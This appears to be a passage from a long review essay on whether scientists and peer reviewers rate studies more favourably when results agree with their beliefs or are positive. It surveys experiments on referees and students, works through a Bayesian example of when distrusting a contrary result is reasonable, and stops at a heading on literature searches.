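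Telepathy is also an extreme case. Few scientific questions divide people so sharply, and most researchers have moderate views on most questions they read about. According to MacCoun's summary of the experiments that followed Lord and colleagues, the tendency to rate agreeable evidence more highly is robust among people with extreme attitudes but hard to reproduce among people with moderate ones. In Koehler's laboratory experiment, the effect was also smaller for weak beliefs. A scientist who leans slightly towards one theory is therefore probably much fairer than either camp in the telepathy survey.

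### What scientists think they should do

MacCoun cites Koehler's paper as evidence that scientists endorse norms like Merton's, which include disinterestedness, or putting one's prejudices aside. This makes it more surprising that they let a study's result affect their ratings. Scientists who accept disinterestedness as a norm would presumably be uncomfortable to learn that the result had changed their opinion of the method, even though Koehler argued that Bayesian reasoning might justify such a change.

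People who agree that they should judge evidence impartially may still fail to do so. In a 1984 experiment, Lord and colleagues told some students to be as unbiased as possible, but the students still favoured the evidence they agreed with. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked students how they would have judged the same study if it had found the opposite. This fits the idea that much of the bias is "cold", meaning that it comes from how people reason rather than from what they want to be true, since people who are already trying to be fair need a method more than encouragement. MacCoun doubts that the experiment supports this conclusion, because a new way of thinking about the evidence might also correct a bias that began with wishful thinking. Referees could easily ask themselves the same question, though it may not work as well for specialists as it did for students.

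### Overall verdicts and specific criteria

In both of Koehler's experiments, the agreement effect was larger for general judgments, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. An earlier experiment on referees' politics had produced a similar pattern.

Abramowitz, Gomes and Abramowitz (1975), in *Publish or Politic*, recruited more liberal and less liberal referees, some of them specialists in the area and others not. Each read one of two versions of a short report comparing the psychological well-being of student political activists with that of other students. The versions were the same except that the researchers had swapped activists and non-activists throughout the results and discussion, so a finding that favoured the activists in one version favoured the non-activists in the other.

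The referees believed they were helping to test a standard evaluation form. They rated how publishable the article was and how well it met specific criteria of scientific quality. Their politics sometimes biased their ratings of publishability, but the researchers found little sign of bias in the ratings on specific criteria. The researchers suggest that personal involvement in the issue contributes to the bias.

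The effect was not consistent. The experiment also compared more liberal referees with less liberal ones, a milder contrast than one between liberals and conservatives, so it may have had trouble detecting bias of any kind. Since the referees thought they were testing a form, they may have filled it in more carefully than they would have for a journal.

Even so, the homeopathy experiment had a similar pattern, with a significant gap in ratings of importance but not in ratings of specific aspects. One likely reason is that specific questions leave less room for opinion. A reader can check whether the judges in a telepathy experiment knew the right picture, but readers have no agreed way to combine that fact with a dozen others into a verdict on the whole study. A reader who dislikes the result can give more weight to the study's faults without getting any fact wrong.

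A referee's verdict on publication depends on more than the study's method. A liberal referee might think both versions equally well done and still worry about how politicians would use a finding that activists were disturbed. That worry would bias the verdict politically even though the referee had not misjudged the science.

This limits how much detailed review forms can help journals. A referee may answer every specific question fairly and then recommend rejection for a reason that appears in none of the answers. But the form would at least let an editor ask the referee why a paper with good marks on every criterion should be firmly rejected.

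### Students who state their views first

Experiments with students are easier to run on a large scale, and researchers can ask participants about their beliefs instead of inferring them from group membership. Masnick and Zimmerman (2009), in *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, asked 94 participants what they believed about a study's outcome before showing them a report of it. Participants whose belief the report confirmed rated the method more positively and found the results more obvious, important and interesting.

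Masnick and Zimmerman wanted to know whether confirmation bias or hindsight bias would have the stronger effect when a result contradicted readers' expectations. Hindsight bias is the feeling that one knew the answer all along, after learning it. It should make people accept a surprising result as obvious, especially when there is a neat explanation for it. Some reports included an explanation and others did not. The explanation affected how obvious and interesting readers found the results, but not their ratings of the method. So a good explanation for a result does not seem to make readers who expected something else less critical of the study's method.

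These participants had only made a prediction and had far less invested in the outcome than a parapsychologist has in telepathy. Their results, like those of Koehler's graduate students, suggest that the agreement effect can appear without much commitment. The drawback is that people choose their own predictions. If most of them predict the more plausible outcome, the reports that confirm their beliefs will also tend to be the more plausible ones.

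In a much larger experiment, reported in *Seeing What You Believe*, Kares, Vesper and colleagues compared the effects of belief and study quality. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plan publicly before collecting the data. The 723 participants, all psychology undergraduates, read summaries of fictional studies and rated how credible the research was. The studies' findings favoured either the political left or the political right, and their methods were either good or bad.

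Students found research more credible when it suited their own politics, but method quality was also a strong and consistent predictor of credibility. The researchers also checked for a three-way interaction, which would have meant that the effect of politics differed between good and bad studies, for example because students excused a poor method when they liked the findings. They found no such interaction, so a better method probably made a study more believable by about the same amount whether or not the student liked its conclusion, though even a sample of this size could miss a small interaction.

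This is more encouraging than the death-penalty experiment, in which either research method could look better or worse to students depending on its result. Lord and colleagues gave their students two methods that were both open to criticism, whereas Kares and colleagues made one clearly better than the other. Belief probably has the most influence when a study's quality is debatable, as it often is in published studies on disputed questions.

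The psychology students were politically well to the left of a representative sample of young adults. The experiment therefore included fewer people on the right and is less informative about them. The skew also suggests that psychology's future referees may mostly share a political outlook, which would weaken peer review as a safeguard.

### Whether training helps

Few of the experiments described so far gave students and scientists the same test. Doebel and Hassani (2023) did so in a study presented as a conference poster, *Prior Beliefs about Hypotheses Affect Psychological Scientists' and Undergraduates' Evaluations of Hypothetical Research Findings*. They showed undergraduates and psychological scientists hypothetical results of varying strength from experiments and correlational studies. Everyone could recognise weak results from a correlational study, but only the graduate students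 and faculty recognised weak results from an experiment. The scientists' evaluations also depended more on whether they believed the hypothesis than the undergraduates' did.

Training therefore seems to have made these scientists better judges of evidence without making them less influenced by their beliefs. A short poster is weak evidence for this, but the finding fits Koehler's evidence that stronger beliefs have larger effects, since psychologists probably have firmer opinions about psychological hypotheses than undergraduates do.

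Some evidence points the other way. In *How to evaluate an argument like a scientist*, Jarrett (2016) describes research in which advanced doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers judged arguments by their quality and internal consistency, not by their own knowledge or opinions. The task may explain part of the difference, because readers can check an argument's consistency from the text alone. To judge an experiment, they have to decide whether the researchers really did what they describe and left nothing out, and readers may fill any gaps with what they already believe.

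These experiments are weak evidence of how large the effects would be in chemistry or physics. Koehler's graduate students came from the sciences more broadly, but most of the experiments that measured or compared beliefs used psychologists, psychology students or people with a declared position on telepathy. A chemist who distrusts a result can sometimes repeat the reaction within a week, which is a better test than rereading the method section. Where repeating the work would take years, as with a large clinical trial, a reader has to rely on the written report and her own opinion of what it ought to have found, much as Koehler's participants did.

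## Do referees prefer agreement, or positive results?

Most researchers run a study because they expect it to find an effect. A doctor tests a drug that she thinks will work, and the colleagues who review her trial may well agree. If they rate the trial more highly when it finds a benefit, they may be favouring a result that fits their beliefs. Or they may be showing positive-outcome bias, which is a preference for studies that find an effect, regardless of what the reviewer believes.

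The two explanations make different predictions only when some readers expect a study to find nothing.

| | Reader expects an effect | Reader expects no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Study reports an effect | Both biases raise the rating | Positive-outcome bias raises the rating, confirmation bias lowers it |
| Study reports no effect | Both biases lower the rating | Positive-outcome bias lowers the rating, confirmation bias raises it |

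We can distinguish a bias towards agreement from a bias towards positive results by looking at readers who expect no effect. If they prefer the study that found an effect, they have a positive-outcome bias, and if they prefer the study that found none, they are favouring agreement. If they rate the two equally, they may have neither bias, or both in equal strength. Readers who expect an effect can't be used for this, because both biases would lead them to prefer the study that found one.

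### Two orthopaedic journals

Gwendolyn Emerson, Seth Leopold and colleagues (2010) sent a report of an invented trial to 238 referees for two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews. Each referee received one of two versions at random. One version reported a positive result and the other reported no difference between the treatments. According to BioMed Central's *Publication bias* (2009), the manuscript met the CONSORT standards, a widely used set of rules for reporting trials. The researchers had planted errors in it.

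| | Positive version | No-difference version |
|---|---|---|
| Referees who recommended publication | 97.3% | 80.0% |
| Average number of planted errors found | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Average score for method | 8.24 | 7.53 |

None of these gaps is likely to be due to chance. Four in five referees recommended the no-difference version, but the share who did not was about seven times as high as for the positive version. This difference is hard to defend on practical grounds, since surgeons also need to know when one treatment is no better than another.

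Referees who read the no-difference version found twice as many errors. The misprint in Mahoney's manuscript produced a similar pattern, which seemed to show that referees search harder when they disagree. But the orthopaedic trial suggests that a null result, meaning a finding of no clear effect, may be enough to make them search harder. Neither group searched very well, which is normal. Boudreau, in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, describes an experiment at the medical journal *BMJ* in which referees found only about two of eight planted errors.

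All three gaps may be forms of positive-outcome bias, as EASE lists them, but the comparison doesn't establish this because the researchers varied the result without also varying what referees expected. If most of the referees thought the treatment worked, the no-difference result contradicted their expectations, and confirmation bias would predict the same three gaps.

### A weaker preference at a conference

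In *Metascience on Peer Review*, Malte Elson, Markus Huff and Sonja Utz report a smaller effect from an experiment at a psychology conference they organised in 2015. They placed an invented abstract among the real submissions. Each of 127 referees received a version whose main result was either statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it, or nonsignificant.

*Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* reports that referees scored the version with significant results about one point higher on a ten-point scale. (Its author, Neuroskeptic, is a pseudonymous blogger who gave the conference's keynote talk.) The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), and the organisers doubted that it was large enough to have much effect on which abstracts were accepted. They also told some referees that the study was original and others that it was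 a replication, which made no difference.

It is hard to say whether journal referees would show a stronger or weaker preference than the conference's referees did. A 300-word abstract gives a referee little to judge apart from the result, which should strengthen the preference. But the conference's organisers supported open science, and their referees may have been unusually aware of publication bias, the tendency for positive results to get published more easily than null ones.

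An earlier experiment by Atkinson and colleagues, with referees for a psychology journal, found a much larger effect. According to *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026), referees were about three times less likely to reject a manuscript with a significant result than the same manuscript with a weaker result. Those who rejected it often thought they were objecting to the design, which was the same in every version.

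### Telling readers what to expect

None of these experiments varied what the referees expected. *The Null Result Penalty* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2022) did, with 480 economists who each read short descriptions of four studies. One study was a trial of $8,000 grants for students from low-income families. In one version of the description, the grants raised the share of students who finished a degree by 6.6 percentage points, and in the other by 1.1. The standard error, which measures how uncertain an estimate is, was 2.9 in both versions, so the null result was as precise as the positive one. Some descriptions also included a forecast by experts of either a sizeable effect or almost none.

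On average, the economists thought a study's chance of publication was 14.1 percentage points lower when it had a null result. They also rated its quality lower, by a little over a third of a standard deviation. The gap in the estimated chance of publication was 6.3 points larger when experts had forecast an effect than when there was no forecast. A forecast of no effect made no significant difference to the gap, though it should have shrunk or reversed it if the economists simply favoured expected results.

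This is good evidence that economists mark down null results even when experts predicted them. The evidence that expectations also matter is weaker. The difference between the two kinds of forecast was not quite significant (p = 0.073), and a forecast of an effect did not significantly change how readers rated the quality of a null result. An expert's forecast is also a poor substitute for the reader's own belief. An economist who has spent years arguing that grants work may still expect an effect after reading that 24 experts predicted none.

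### Significant results and confirmed hypotheses

*Publication Bias in Academic Decision-Making in Clinical Psychology* (Schiekiera, Eichel and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of significance from that of a different kind of expectation, the hypothesis stated in the paper. In four online experiments, 303 clinical-psychology researchers each judged 16 invented abstracts. The results could be significant or nonsignificant, and could fit or contradict the hypothesis.

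Statistical significance and agreement with the hypothesis often go together, but they don't have to. Suppose a team predicts that therapy A will relieve panic attacks better than therapy B, and B turns out to be clearly better. The result is significant, but it contradicts the hypothesis. If another team predicts no difference between the therapies and finds none, its result is nonsignificant but fits the hypothesis.

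Every researcher judged both significant and nonsignificant abstracts, so Schiekiera and colleagues could compare each person's ratings of the two kinds instead of comparing separate groups. But some people who see 16 abstracts may work out what is changing and try to look fair. That would tend to hide a bias, so it probably doesn't explain the observed preference.

The participants judged each abstract twice. They first gave a quick, intuitive answer about how likely it was to be submitted, read or cited, and rated how right that answer felt. Then they thought about it and answered again. This procedure comes from dual-process theory, which holds that people make many judgments quickly and automatically, and sometimes correct them by deliberate thinking. In some versions of the theory, people reconsider when their first answer doesn't feel right. If researchers prefer significant results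 only as a hasty reaction, the preference should fade when they have time to think, especially among those who felt unsure of their first answer.

The researchers thought that abstracts with nonsignificant results were less likely to reach a journal, be read or be cited, and they rarely changed their first answers when given the chance to revise them. Those who felt less sure of an answer were no more likely to change it. They showed no similar bias against results that contradicted the hypothesis. "We had expected hypothesis-inconsistency to matter more," Schiekiera said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Are Psychological Scientists Overvaluing Significance?*, citing past debates about confirmation bias as the reason.

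### Why a second look didn't help

Asking referees to slow down is therefore unlikely to reduce positive-outcome bias much, but the reason is less clear. The participants may have been making a sensible prediction. Schiekiera says that careers and funding depend on publishing in prestigious journals, which often reward positive results, and that researchers come to feel that null results "don't count." Someone who believes this will expect a null result to attract few citations, however long she thinks about it and whatever her own opinion of the study.

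Another possibility is that researchers misunderstand the statistics. In a second experiment, Chopra and colleagues asked 95 graduate students and early-career economists how precisely each study had estimated its main result. The participants rated null results as less precise by about 1.3 standard deviations, although the standard errors were the same. People who confuse a small effect with an imprecise estimate won't necessarily notice the mistake on a second look. People who had just given an answer may also not have wanted to contradict themselves.

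If the participants were mostly predicting what others would do, the preference should be weaker when researchers ask only about quality. Augusteijn and colleagues asked only about quality, using an abstract on sex differences in test anxiety. Among the 343 academics who judged it as a journal submission, the average rating was 3.55 out of 7 when the main result was significant and 3.54 when it was not. The significant result also confirmed the hypothesis and the nonsignificant one contradicted it, so neither significance nor agreement with the hypothesis seems to have affected the ratings.

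I would not put too much weight on this, because Chopra's economists did rate null results as lower in quality. Also, every version of Augusteijn's abstract reported that anxiety rose more among women than among men. Only support for the proposed explanation of this difference varied, so even the "nonsignificant" version had a finding to report.

### The paper's hypothesis and the reader's belief

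The 2025 experiments do not rule out confirmation bias among clinical psychologists, because a paper's hypothesis is what its authors predicted, and its readers may have predicted something else. A psychologist who has always preferred therapy B will be pleased when a team that expected A to win finds that B works better. If half the readers favour A and half favour B, their reactions could cancel out, and whether the result fits the hypothesis would seem not to matter even though every reader was biased.

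The finding is still some evidence against a strong agreement effect. Authors often predict what most of their field already believes, so a result that fits the hypothesis often agrees with most readers too. A strong agreement effect would therefore probably have made some difference to the ratings.

Mahoney considered results agreeable if they fitted what behaviourists believed about rewards. These are easy to confuse with results that confirm the manuscript's stated hypothesis, which Boudreau says Mahoney's referees favoured.

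### Authors, referees and editors

Schiekiera's participants judged whether abstracts would be submitted, read or cited, none of which is a referee's decision. In *The role of results in deciding to publish*, Muradchanian, Hoekstra and colleagues (2023) asked about that decision directly. They described one study with a significant result (p = 0.02) and one with a nonsignificant result (p = 0.26), and asked people to respond as authors, referees or editors on a scale from 0 to 100%.

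| Role | Decision | Average advantage for the significant result | Practically no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors (65) | Write up and submit | 25 points | 45% |
| Referees (60) | Recommend publication | 14 points | 60% |
| Editors (171) | Accept | 17 points | 48% |

Most referees treated the two results almost identically, so the average preference of 14 points comes from a minority with a strong preference of roughly 35 points. Authors had the largest average preference, but the groups were too small to show reliably whether authors, referees and editors differ. Only about one in ten of the researchers invited to answer as authors or referees did so.

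People may also behave differently when a real paper is in front of them. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* (Olson, Rennie and colleagues, 2002) followed manuscripts submitted to a medical journal. After adjustment for study quality, the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results as for negative ones. The confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 1.96, so the odds could have been slightly lower for positive results or nearly twice as high. The study therefore doesn't establish that editors are just as likely to accept nonsignificant results, though the Association for Psychological Science cites it, among others, for that claim.

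Records of this kind also miss papers that authors never submit. If authors submit only their best null results, a fair journal should accept those papers more often than positive ones, so equal acceptance rates could hide a bias against null results.

A Registered Report extends Mahoney's remedy and avoids both biases, because the journal reviews the plan and agrees in principle to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. Jennifer Tackett, who edits *Clinical Psychological Science*, says clinical psychologists have been slow to adopt the format.

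### When readers prefer the null result

Positive-outcome bias can't be the whole explanation for referees' preferences, because they don't prefer positive results on every topic. The psychologists Goodstein and Brazis tested were harsher on an astrology study when it found evidence for astrology, and the sceptics Koehler tested rated a telepathy experiment higher when it found no evidence of telepathy.

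Astrology and telepathy are unusual, though, because many scientists are almost certain that there is no effect to find. The economists in Chopra's study had no reason to be so sure about student grants, and they rated studies with null results lower even when experts had predicted those results. A referee's belief probably has to be firm to outweigh the general preference for positive results. When an ordinary trial of a plausible treatment finds no effect, much of the penalty from referees may have little to do with their beliefs. The orthopaedic trial is therefore a poorer guide to confirmation bias than Mahoney's much smaller experiment, in which both of the clear results reported an effect.

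## When it is reasonable to distrust a study for its result

If a careful-looking trial found that smoking protects people from lung cancer, most doctors would rightly suspect a mistake, even if they could not find one in the paper. Decades of evidence point the other way, and studies can go wrong in ways that a paper does not reveal, for instance when someone mislabels a column of data. It can therefore be reasonable for scientists to trust a study less because of its result, since a study that contradicts a well-supported claim is more likely to be flawed than one that agrees with it.

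Lord and colleagues partly accepted this defence of the students they studied. They saw nothing wrong with thinking better of a study because it fits what one has good reason to believe. According to MacCoun, they objected that the students then used the evidence to strengthen the same belief that had justified judging it unevenly. A small calculation shows how readers can be right to think less of a study that contradicts their beliefs and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

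### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief:

P(h|e) = P(h) × P(e|h) ÷ P(e)

In Bayes' rule, h is a hypothesis and e is evidence. P(h) is how probable the hypothesis seemed beforehand, P(e|h) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(e) is how probable the evidence was overall. The result, P(h|e), is how probable the hypothesis should seem afterwards. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) justifies the rule on the grounds that people who update in other ways need more evidence, on average, to become equally accurate.

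Suppose a reader is 90% sure of a claim. She thinks that a typical study in the field has a 70% chance of being sound. Sound studies report the truth 90% of the time, and unsound ones are no better than a coin flip. If she met 1,000 situations like this, she should expect the following:

| Claim | Study | Number | Result agrees with the claim | Result contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Sound | 630 | 567 | 63 |
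| True | Unsound | 270 | 135 | 135 |
| False | Sound | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| False | Unsound | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 724 | 276 |

Of the 724 studies that agree with the claim, 574 (about 79%) are sound, compared with 126 of the 276 that contradict it (about 46%). The reader was initially 70% confident that any given study was sound, so she should trust a study that agrees with the claim somewhat more and one that contradicts it much less, even if the two papers describe identical methods.

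But she should also become less sure of the claim, even if she thinks the study is probably unsound. The claim is true in 198 of the 276 cases with a contrary result, so her belief should fall from 90% to about 72%.

How much more a reader should trust a study that agrees with her depends on how sure she was beforehand. If she was 60% sure instead of 90%, she should put the chance that the study is sound at 73% after an agreeable result and 66% after a contrary one. If she had no opinion either way, she should leave it at 70%. Koehler's finding that the agreement effect is larger among people with strong beliefs is therefore not in itself a sign of irrationality.

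Readers may also reasonably draw different conclusions from equally good studies of different claims. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings* argues that, after the same positive result, it may be right to accept a plausible medical treatment and to regard an implausible one as unproven. With the numbers used here, a positive study would raise the probability that a treatment works from 50% to 78%, but from 1% to only about 3.5%.

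### Counting the same result twice

It is a mistake to use the result twice, first to mark the study down and then to justify a smaller change of mind. Suppose the reader decides from its result that the contrary study has only a 46% chance of being sound. If she then goes back to her original 90% and works out how much a study of that quality should move her, she arrives at about 81% instead of 72%.

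This is wrong because the calculation already allows for unsound studies. A contrary result has a 78% chance of appearing if the claim is false and a 22% chance if it is true, and both figures include the coin flips. The result should therefore cut the odds on the claim by a factor of about 3.5, from 9 to 1 to roughly 2.5 to 1. A reader who puts the 46% back into the calculation cuts them by a factor of only about 2.2.

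The error grows when the evidence is mixed. If the reader sees one study on each side, the two should cancel out and leave her at 90%. If she counts each result twice, she ends up at about 95% or 96%, depending on which she reads first. A sceptic who started at 10% and made the same mistake would fall to 5% or 4%. Double counting could therefore produce the attitude polarization that Lord and colleagues claimed to have found.

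According to the Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how people's values affect what they believe about facts, a reader who counts her prior beliefs twice in this way will still form more accurate beliefs eventually, but more slowly, as long as she also weighs the evidence by valid criteria. If she weighs it only by whether it agrees with her, the group warns, she will get stuck on a wrong answer.

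But a reader can change her mind too little without counting anything twice. Hahn and Harris describe experiments from the 1960s in which people watched coloured chips being drawn from a bag and judged which of two mixtures it held, perhaps 60% red and 40% blue or the reverse. They moved towards the right answer, but not as far as Bayes' rule required. Their careers didn't depend on the answer, so it is probably normal to update somewhat too little even without a belief to defend.

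### Dogmatism and extra scrutiny

The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) examines the same problem without numbers in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, starting with a puzzle from Saul Kripke. If I believe that the death penalty deters murder, I should conclude that any evidence to the contrary is misleading, and it seems sensible to ignore misleading evidence. The usual answer, from Gilbert Harman, is that I may no longer be justified in my belief once the contrary evidence arrives.

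Kelly also objects that what it is reasonable to believe should not depend on the order in which someone gets the evidence. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, a dogmatist who consults both will believe whichever he asked first and dismiss the other, even if he chose the first because her office was nearer.

Kelly thinks the objection also defeats Lord and colleagues' defence of their students, because giving contrary studies less weight is a milder form of dogmatism. Kelly is right about double-counting. In the worked example, an undecided reader who double-counts one study on each side finishes at 57% if she reads the favourable one first and at 43% if she reads it second. But the objection does not apply to a reader who lowers her trust in the study and still changes her mind by the full amount, because she finishes at 50% in either order.

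Kelly defends examining evidence more closely when it contradicts one's beliefs. In one example, Cebes, a character in Plato's *Phaedo*, doubts that people have immortal souls and hears Socrates argue that they do. It would be dogmatic for Cebes to reject the argument just because he disbelieves its conclusion. But his disbelief might instead lead him to search until he finds a real flaw. He would then reject the argument because of the flaw, which would be an equally good reason for someone who believed in immortal souls to reject it.

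The same goes for alternative explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, an opponent of the penalty is more likely to look for another cause. If she finds a plausible one, the figures support deterrence less strongly than they seemed to. Kelly points out that scientists as a group also put much more effort into examining results that don't fit the accepted theory than results that do.

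Checking contrary studies more closely can be an efficient use of a referee's time. In the worked example, once the results are known, the contrary study has a 54% chance of being unsound and the agreeing study has a 21% chance. A referee with one spare hour will probably find more mistakes if she spends it on the contrary study.

The drawback is that she will learn of many faults in the work she disagrees with and few in the work she likes. Kelly compares this with hearing about a man called Leopold from someone who reports only the bad things about him. Thinking badly of Leopold is reasonable until one learns about the filter, but it would then be unreasonable not to reconsider. Kelly concludes that people who know they tend to scrutinise unwelcome evidence more should be less confident of their long-held beliefs. This applies to psychologists who study bias, since they almost certainly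 know about the tendency.

### Trusting a laboratory less

Hahn and Harris defend unequal treatment more broadly. Scientists know most experiments only through other people's reports, and a surprising report should make them less confident in what they believed and less trusting of whoever made the report. Hahn and Harris therefore reject the psychologist Jonathan Baron's "neutral evidence principle", that mixed evidence should leave beliefs unchanged. In their view, people who start with opposite beliefs may reasonably trust different sources, so evidence that looks balanced to an experimenter may not look balanced to them.

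The worked example only partly supports this. A believer at 90% and a sceptic at 10% should disagree about whether a single study is sound, but each should change the odds by the same factor of 3.5. Their disagreement about soundness starts to matter when the same laboratory publishes on something else.

Suppose soundness is a property of the whole laboratory, and its first study contradicted the believer. She now gives the laboratory a 46% chance of being sound, while the sceptic gives it 79%. If it then reports an effect in an unrelated area where neither has an opinion, she should raise her probability that the effect is real from 50% to 68%, and he should raise his from 50% to 82%. Neither is making a mistake by giving the same paper a different weight.

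Hahn and Harris accept that distrusting a study for its result can lead some people badly wrong. They cite Erik Olsson's computer simulation of people who follow Bayes' rule, learn both from the world and from one another, and adjust their trust as they learn. Some came to believe something false and distrust everyone who disagreed, but most reached the truth. Hahn and Harris argue that a way of reasoning can be good on average even if it sometimes fails.

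That is a fair reply to the charge that ordinary people are irrational, but it is less reassuring about science. If the unlucky minority are the specialists in one small field, they will also referee its papers. Averaging over the rest of the population will not help anyone who has to rely on that field.

### When a scientist's result contradicts her own theory

In *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, Eidels (2023) considers the author's prior beliefs rather than the reader's. In one example, Alex has published a dozen papers supporting theory A, and Bea has published about as many supporting theory B. Each then completes an equally rigorous experiment that supports A. Eidels asks whether Bea's result should count for more because it contradicts her earlier work, and leaves the question open.

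The two results should count equally if unsound studies are equally likely to come out either way. But a researcher may be slower to notice a mistake that favours her own theory. Suppose that unsound studies come out the way the author hoped 80% of the time, and the other numbers stay the same. Alex's result should then raise an undecided reader's confidence from 50% to 74%, and Bea's should raise it to 84%. Readers can therefore reasonably find Bea's result more convincing without thinking that she runs a better laboratory.

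The 80% is invented, and the real figure is hard to know partly because researchers rarely record what they believed beforehand. Eidels describes an exception, in which investigators at ten laboratories filled in a questionnaire on their belief in the paranormal, so readers could see who had expected what. They were repeating a 2011 experiment in which the psychologist Daryl Bem reported that people could guess which of two curtains would hide an erotic picture 53.1% of the time, apparently by sensing the future. The ten laboratories found a success rate of 49.89% over 37,836 trials.

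Eidels also suggests estimating a scientist's belief in a theory from the number of papers they have published supporting it. This would be a crude measure, because many supportive papers may show commitment to the theory, but may also mean that tests keep supporting it.

### Demanding stronger proof

Two scientists can agree completely about the evidence and still reach different verdicts. MacCoun explains this with the idea of a standard of proof, the probability a claim must reach before someone accepts it. The right standard depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be:

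standard of proof = cost of accepting a false claim ÷ (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true one)

If accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one, a claim should be accepted when it is more than 50% likely to be true. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad, the threshold rises to 80%. A claim that is 72% likely to be true would meet the first standard but not the second. An official who worries about approving a useless drug may therefore demand stronger evidence from a favourable trial than from an unfavourable one without misreading either.

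This defence covers only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a drug or publish a paper. MacCoun says it cannot justify treating the same data as stronger or weaker evidence. A 1993 experiment by Wilson and colleagues illustrates the difference. Professional scientists were more willing to publish a study when it was important, which is arguably reasonable because missing an important finding does more harm. They also rated an identical method more highly when the topic was important, which MacCoun finds difficult to justify.

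Koehler's defence of the agreement effect has a similar condition. As MacCoun puts the argument, a scientist may let her prior belief affect her conclusion as long as she judges the strength of the new evidence soundly and combines the two consistently. MacCoun doubts that people meet this condition, because much of the research on bias suggests that they misjudge the evidence itself.

### What the defence does not excuse

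A reader can reasonably suspect a result that contradicts her beliefs, because the study may have a flaw she can't see. That suspicion is a much weaker excuse for how she treats the parts she can see. A referee may have good reason to check a contrary paper more closely, as Mahoney's referees perhaps did when they caught the misprint. But if she barely checks a paper she agrees with, finding no mistakes in it is very little evidence of its quality.

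If a reader accepts a report's statement that the judges in a telepathy experiment did not know which picture was correct, she should rate that precaution the same whatever the result, though she may still doubt the study as a whole. Questionnaires often ask how "well conducted" a study was, which could mean either how good the described method is or how likely it is that the researchers carried it out properly. It may therefore be partly reasonable for readers to give higher overall ratings to studies whose results they agree with, but it is harder to defend rating a fully described precaution differently because of the result.

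The defence also relies on the prior belief being well founded. Applying Bayes' rule to a belief of 90% does not show that the belief was justified. If a reader reached it by reading only papers from her own side and never allowed for that, she will be too suspicious of every contrary study. It can be reasonable to read one side first, since nobody can read everything and some sources deserve more trust, but it is a mistake to treat the papers one chose as a fair sample of all the papers that exist.

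### Separating what people believe from what they want

Wanting a claim to be true is not evidence for it, so none of these arguments excuses a scientist who rates a study lower because its result is unwelcome. But ratings alone rarely show whether a scientist was influenced by belief or by preference. *Biased Belief in the Bayesian Brain* argues that most experiments on biased belief, because of their design, produce results that do not clearly conflict with Bayes' rule. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still list as an open problem how to tell whether a measured bias comes from a wish to reach a particular conclusion.

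*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 political partisans, that tried to separate the effects of preferences from those of prior beliefs. Some participants judged the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew whether its results suited their side, and others judged it knowing the results. The blinded ratings served as a benchmark, much like the version without results in Mahoney's experiment. The researchers also measured participants' beliefs and preferences. The early studies measured support for a policy separately from belief that it works, according to the dissertation behind this work, *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (Celniker, 2022). The two can differ, since a person can oppose the death penalty and still think that it deters murder.

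Beliefs and preferences each affected the ratings independently. The effect of preference is the more damaging finding, because Bayes' rule doesn't justify it. But that effect may be overstated, because a few survey questions measure belief imperfectly and what people want is often a clue to what they really think, so some of the effect of belief could be mistaken for an effect of preference. The researchers also count the effect of prior beliefs as bias, which is fair if participants were rating the method as described, but less fair if they were guessing whether the study had problems that the description left out.

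Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, tried to hold belief constant by choosing claims that were equally hard to believe but differed in offensiveness. Forty Dutch undergraduates first rated 18 claims for credibility and offensiveness. In the first experiment, 101 people recruited online then read invented reports supporting three offensive claims, such as that men succeed more than women because they have more mental ability, and three neutral ones, such as that eating pizza every day protects against flu. They rated the studies supporting offensive claims lower on all five questions. Their average rating of how well the researchers had conducted the study was 3.36 out of 5 for the offensive claims and 3.76 for the neutral ones.

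But the claims were not equally credible. The undergraduates had given a credibility rating of 3.85 out of 5 to one neutral claim, that a regular breakfast helps people keep a healthy weight. This raised the average for the neutral claims to about 2.4, compared with about 1.65 for the offensive ones. Participants may have marked the offensive studies down partly because they found the claims harder to believe, which the experiment was supposed to rule out.

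The second experiment, with 141 students, gave weaker results. Participants found the offensive reports less plausible, but the difference in how convincing they found them fell just short of significance. The offensive and neutral reports did not differ significantly on the other three questions, including how well the researchers had done the work. Half the students expected extra money if their ratings matched those of an expert panel, which did not exist. The offer raised their ratings overall but did not reduce the difference between offensive and neutral reports. These results are far too weak to support Colombo and colleagues' conclusion that science free of moral values is psychologically unattainable.

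Neither project specifically tested scientists. The first recruited partisans, and Colombo and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were educated laypeople. They argue that scientists may behave similarly because experienced professionals in other fields, such as doctors and accountants, often show the same biases as students, or slightly weaker ones. They also propose a better experiment, in which all participants would first rate the credibility of the same neutral hypothesis. The researchers would then tell half of them about something morally troubling connected with it, and everyone would judge the same report. Because both groups would be judging the same hypothesis, a difference between them could not come from comparing a claim about breakfast with one about men and women.

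## How belief enters a literature search

In nearly every experiment described so far, the researchers gave participants the studies to judge, whereas a scientist reviewing a question has to find them first.

No experiment appears to have measured scientists' beliefs about a question and then watched them search for studies on it. Researchers have watched scientists search without recording their beliefs, and have recorded beliefs before a search only in members of the public. The evidence that belief distorts scientists' searches is therefore indirect.

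### Scientists searching PubMed

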